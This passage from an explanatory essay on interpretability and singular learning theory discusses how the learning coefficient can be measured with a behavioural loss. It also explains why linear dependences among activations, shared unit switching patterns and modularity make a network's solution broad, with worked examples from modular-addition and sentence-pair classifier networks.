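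A half-trained network also poses a technical problem, because λ is defined at a minimum of the loss and the network hasn't reached one. Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original. This loss is zero at the network's current parameters, so they are always a minimum. Like the KL divergence that Scherlis and Belrose use, it also distinguishes networks that make different predictions but have the same average loss.

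This measure still counts noise and leftover parts if they affect the outputs. In Nanda's modular-addition transformer, for example, removing some parts lowered the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues would treat two such networks as implementing the same function if they behaved alike without those parts. This is one reason they measure λ at a chosen loss scale, although how to choose the scale is still an open question.

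### Why a solution is cheap or broad

A low learning coefficient shows that a solution leaves many parameters free, but not why. A mechanistic account can explain this. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues show that each linear dependence among the activations in one layer frees as many parameters as the next layer has units.

Suppose a layer of 100 units feeds a layer of 500 through 50,000 weights. If a sentence-pair classifier reduces each pair to a single count of shared words, the 100 activations are all multiples of that count. This gives 99 linear dependences among the activations, which leave 49,500 of the weights free to vary and 500 that matter. If a classifier that uses word order must carry 20 independent quantities through the same layer, 10,000 weights matter, so its solution should be narrower.

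Units that always switch on for the same inputs can also add free directions. Ten rectified units with different switching patterns contribute ten free directions, since we can rescale each unit separately. If all ten share a pattern, they contribute up to 100, because we can also mix their signals and undo the mixing in the next layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue, less rigorously, that modular networks should leave more parameters free, and they use this idea to search for modules. In the cross-shaped loss (w₁w₂)², where λ is ½, each parameter can vary freely only while the other is zero, which suggests why interactions might matter. If w₁ and w₂ belonged to modules that did not interact, both could vary at once, and λ would be 0. A search based on such interactions might find groups of units that work together even when no one has guessed what they do.

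Mechanistic accounts can also explain why a different set-up favours a different solution. Zhong and colleagues attribute the switch from pizza to clock to the operations each algorithm needs. A high attention rate makes multiplication available, which the clock uses, while wider layers strengthen the rectified units that the pizza uses. This doesn't establish that the clock region becomes larger at high attention rates, because the clock might only become quicker to learn. Estimating λ for both kinds of network at several attention rates would help distinguish the two possibilities.

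The geometric explanation of the ten classifiers would be most convincing if someone examined the internals of run 3 and found that it reduces each pair to a count. If the network instead carried 20 independent quantities through that layer and still relied on word overlap, there would be much less reason to think the overlap region is larger, even though nine of the ten runs ended there.
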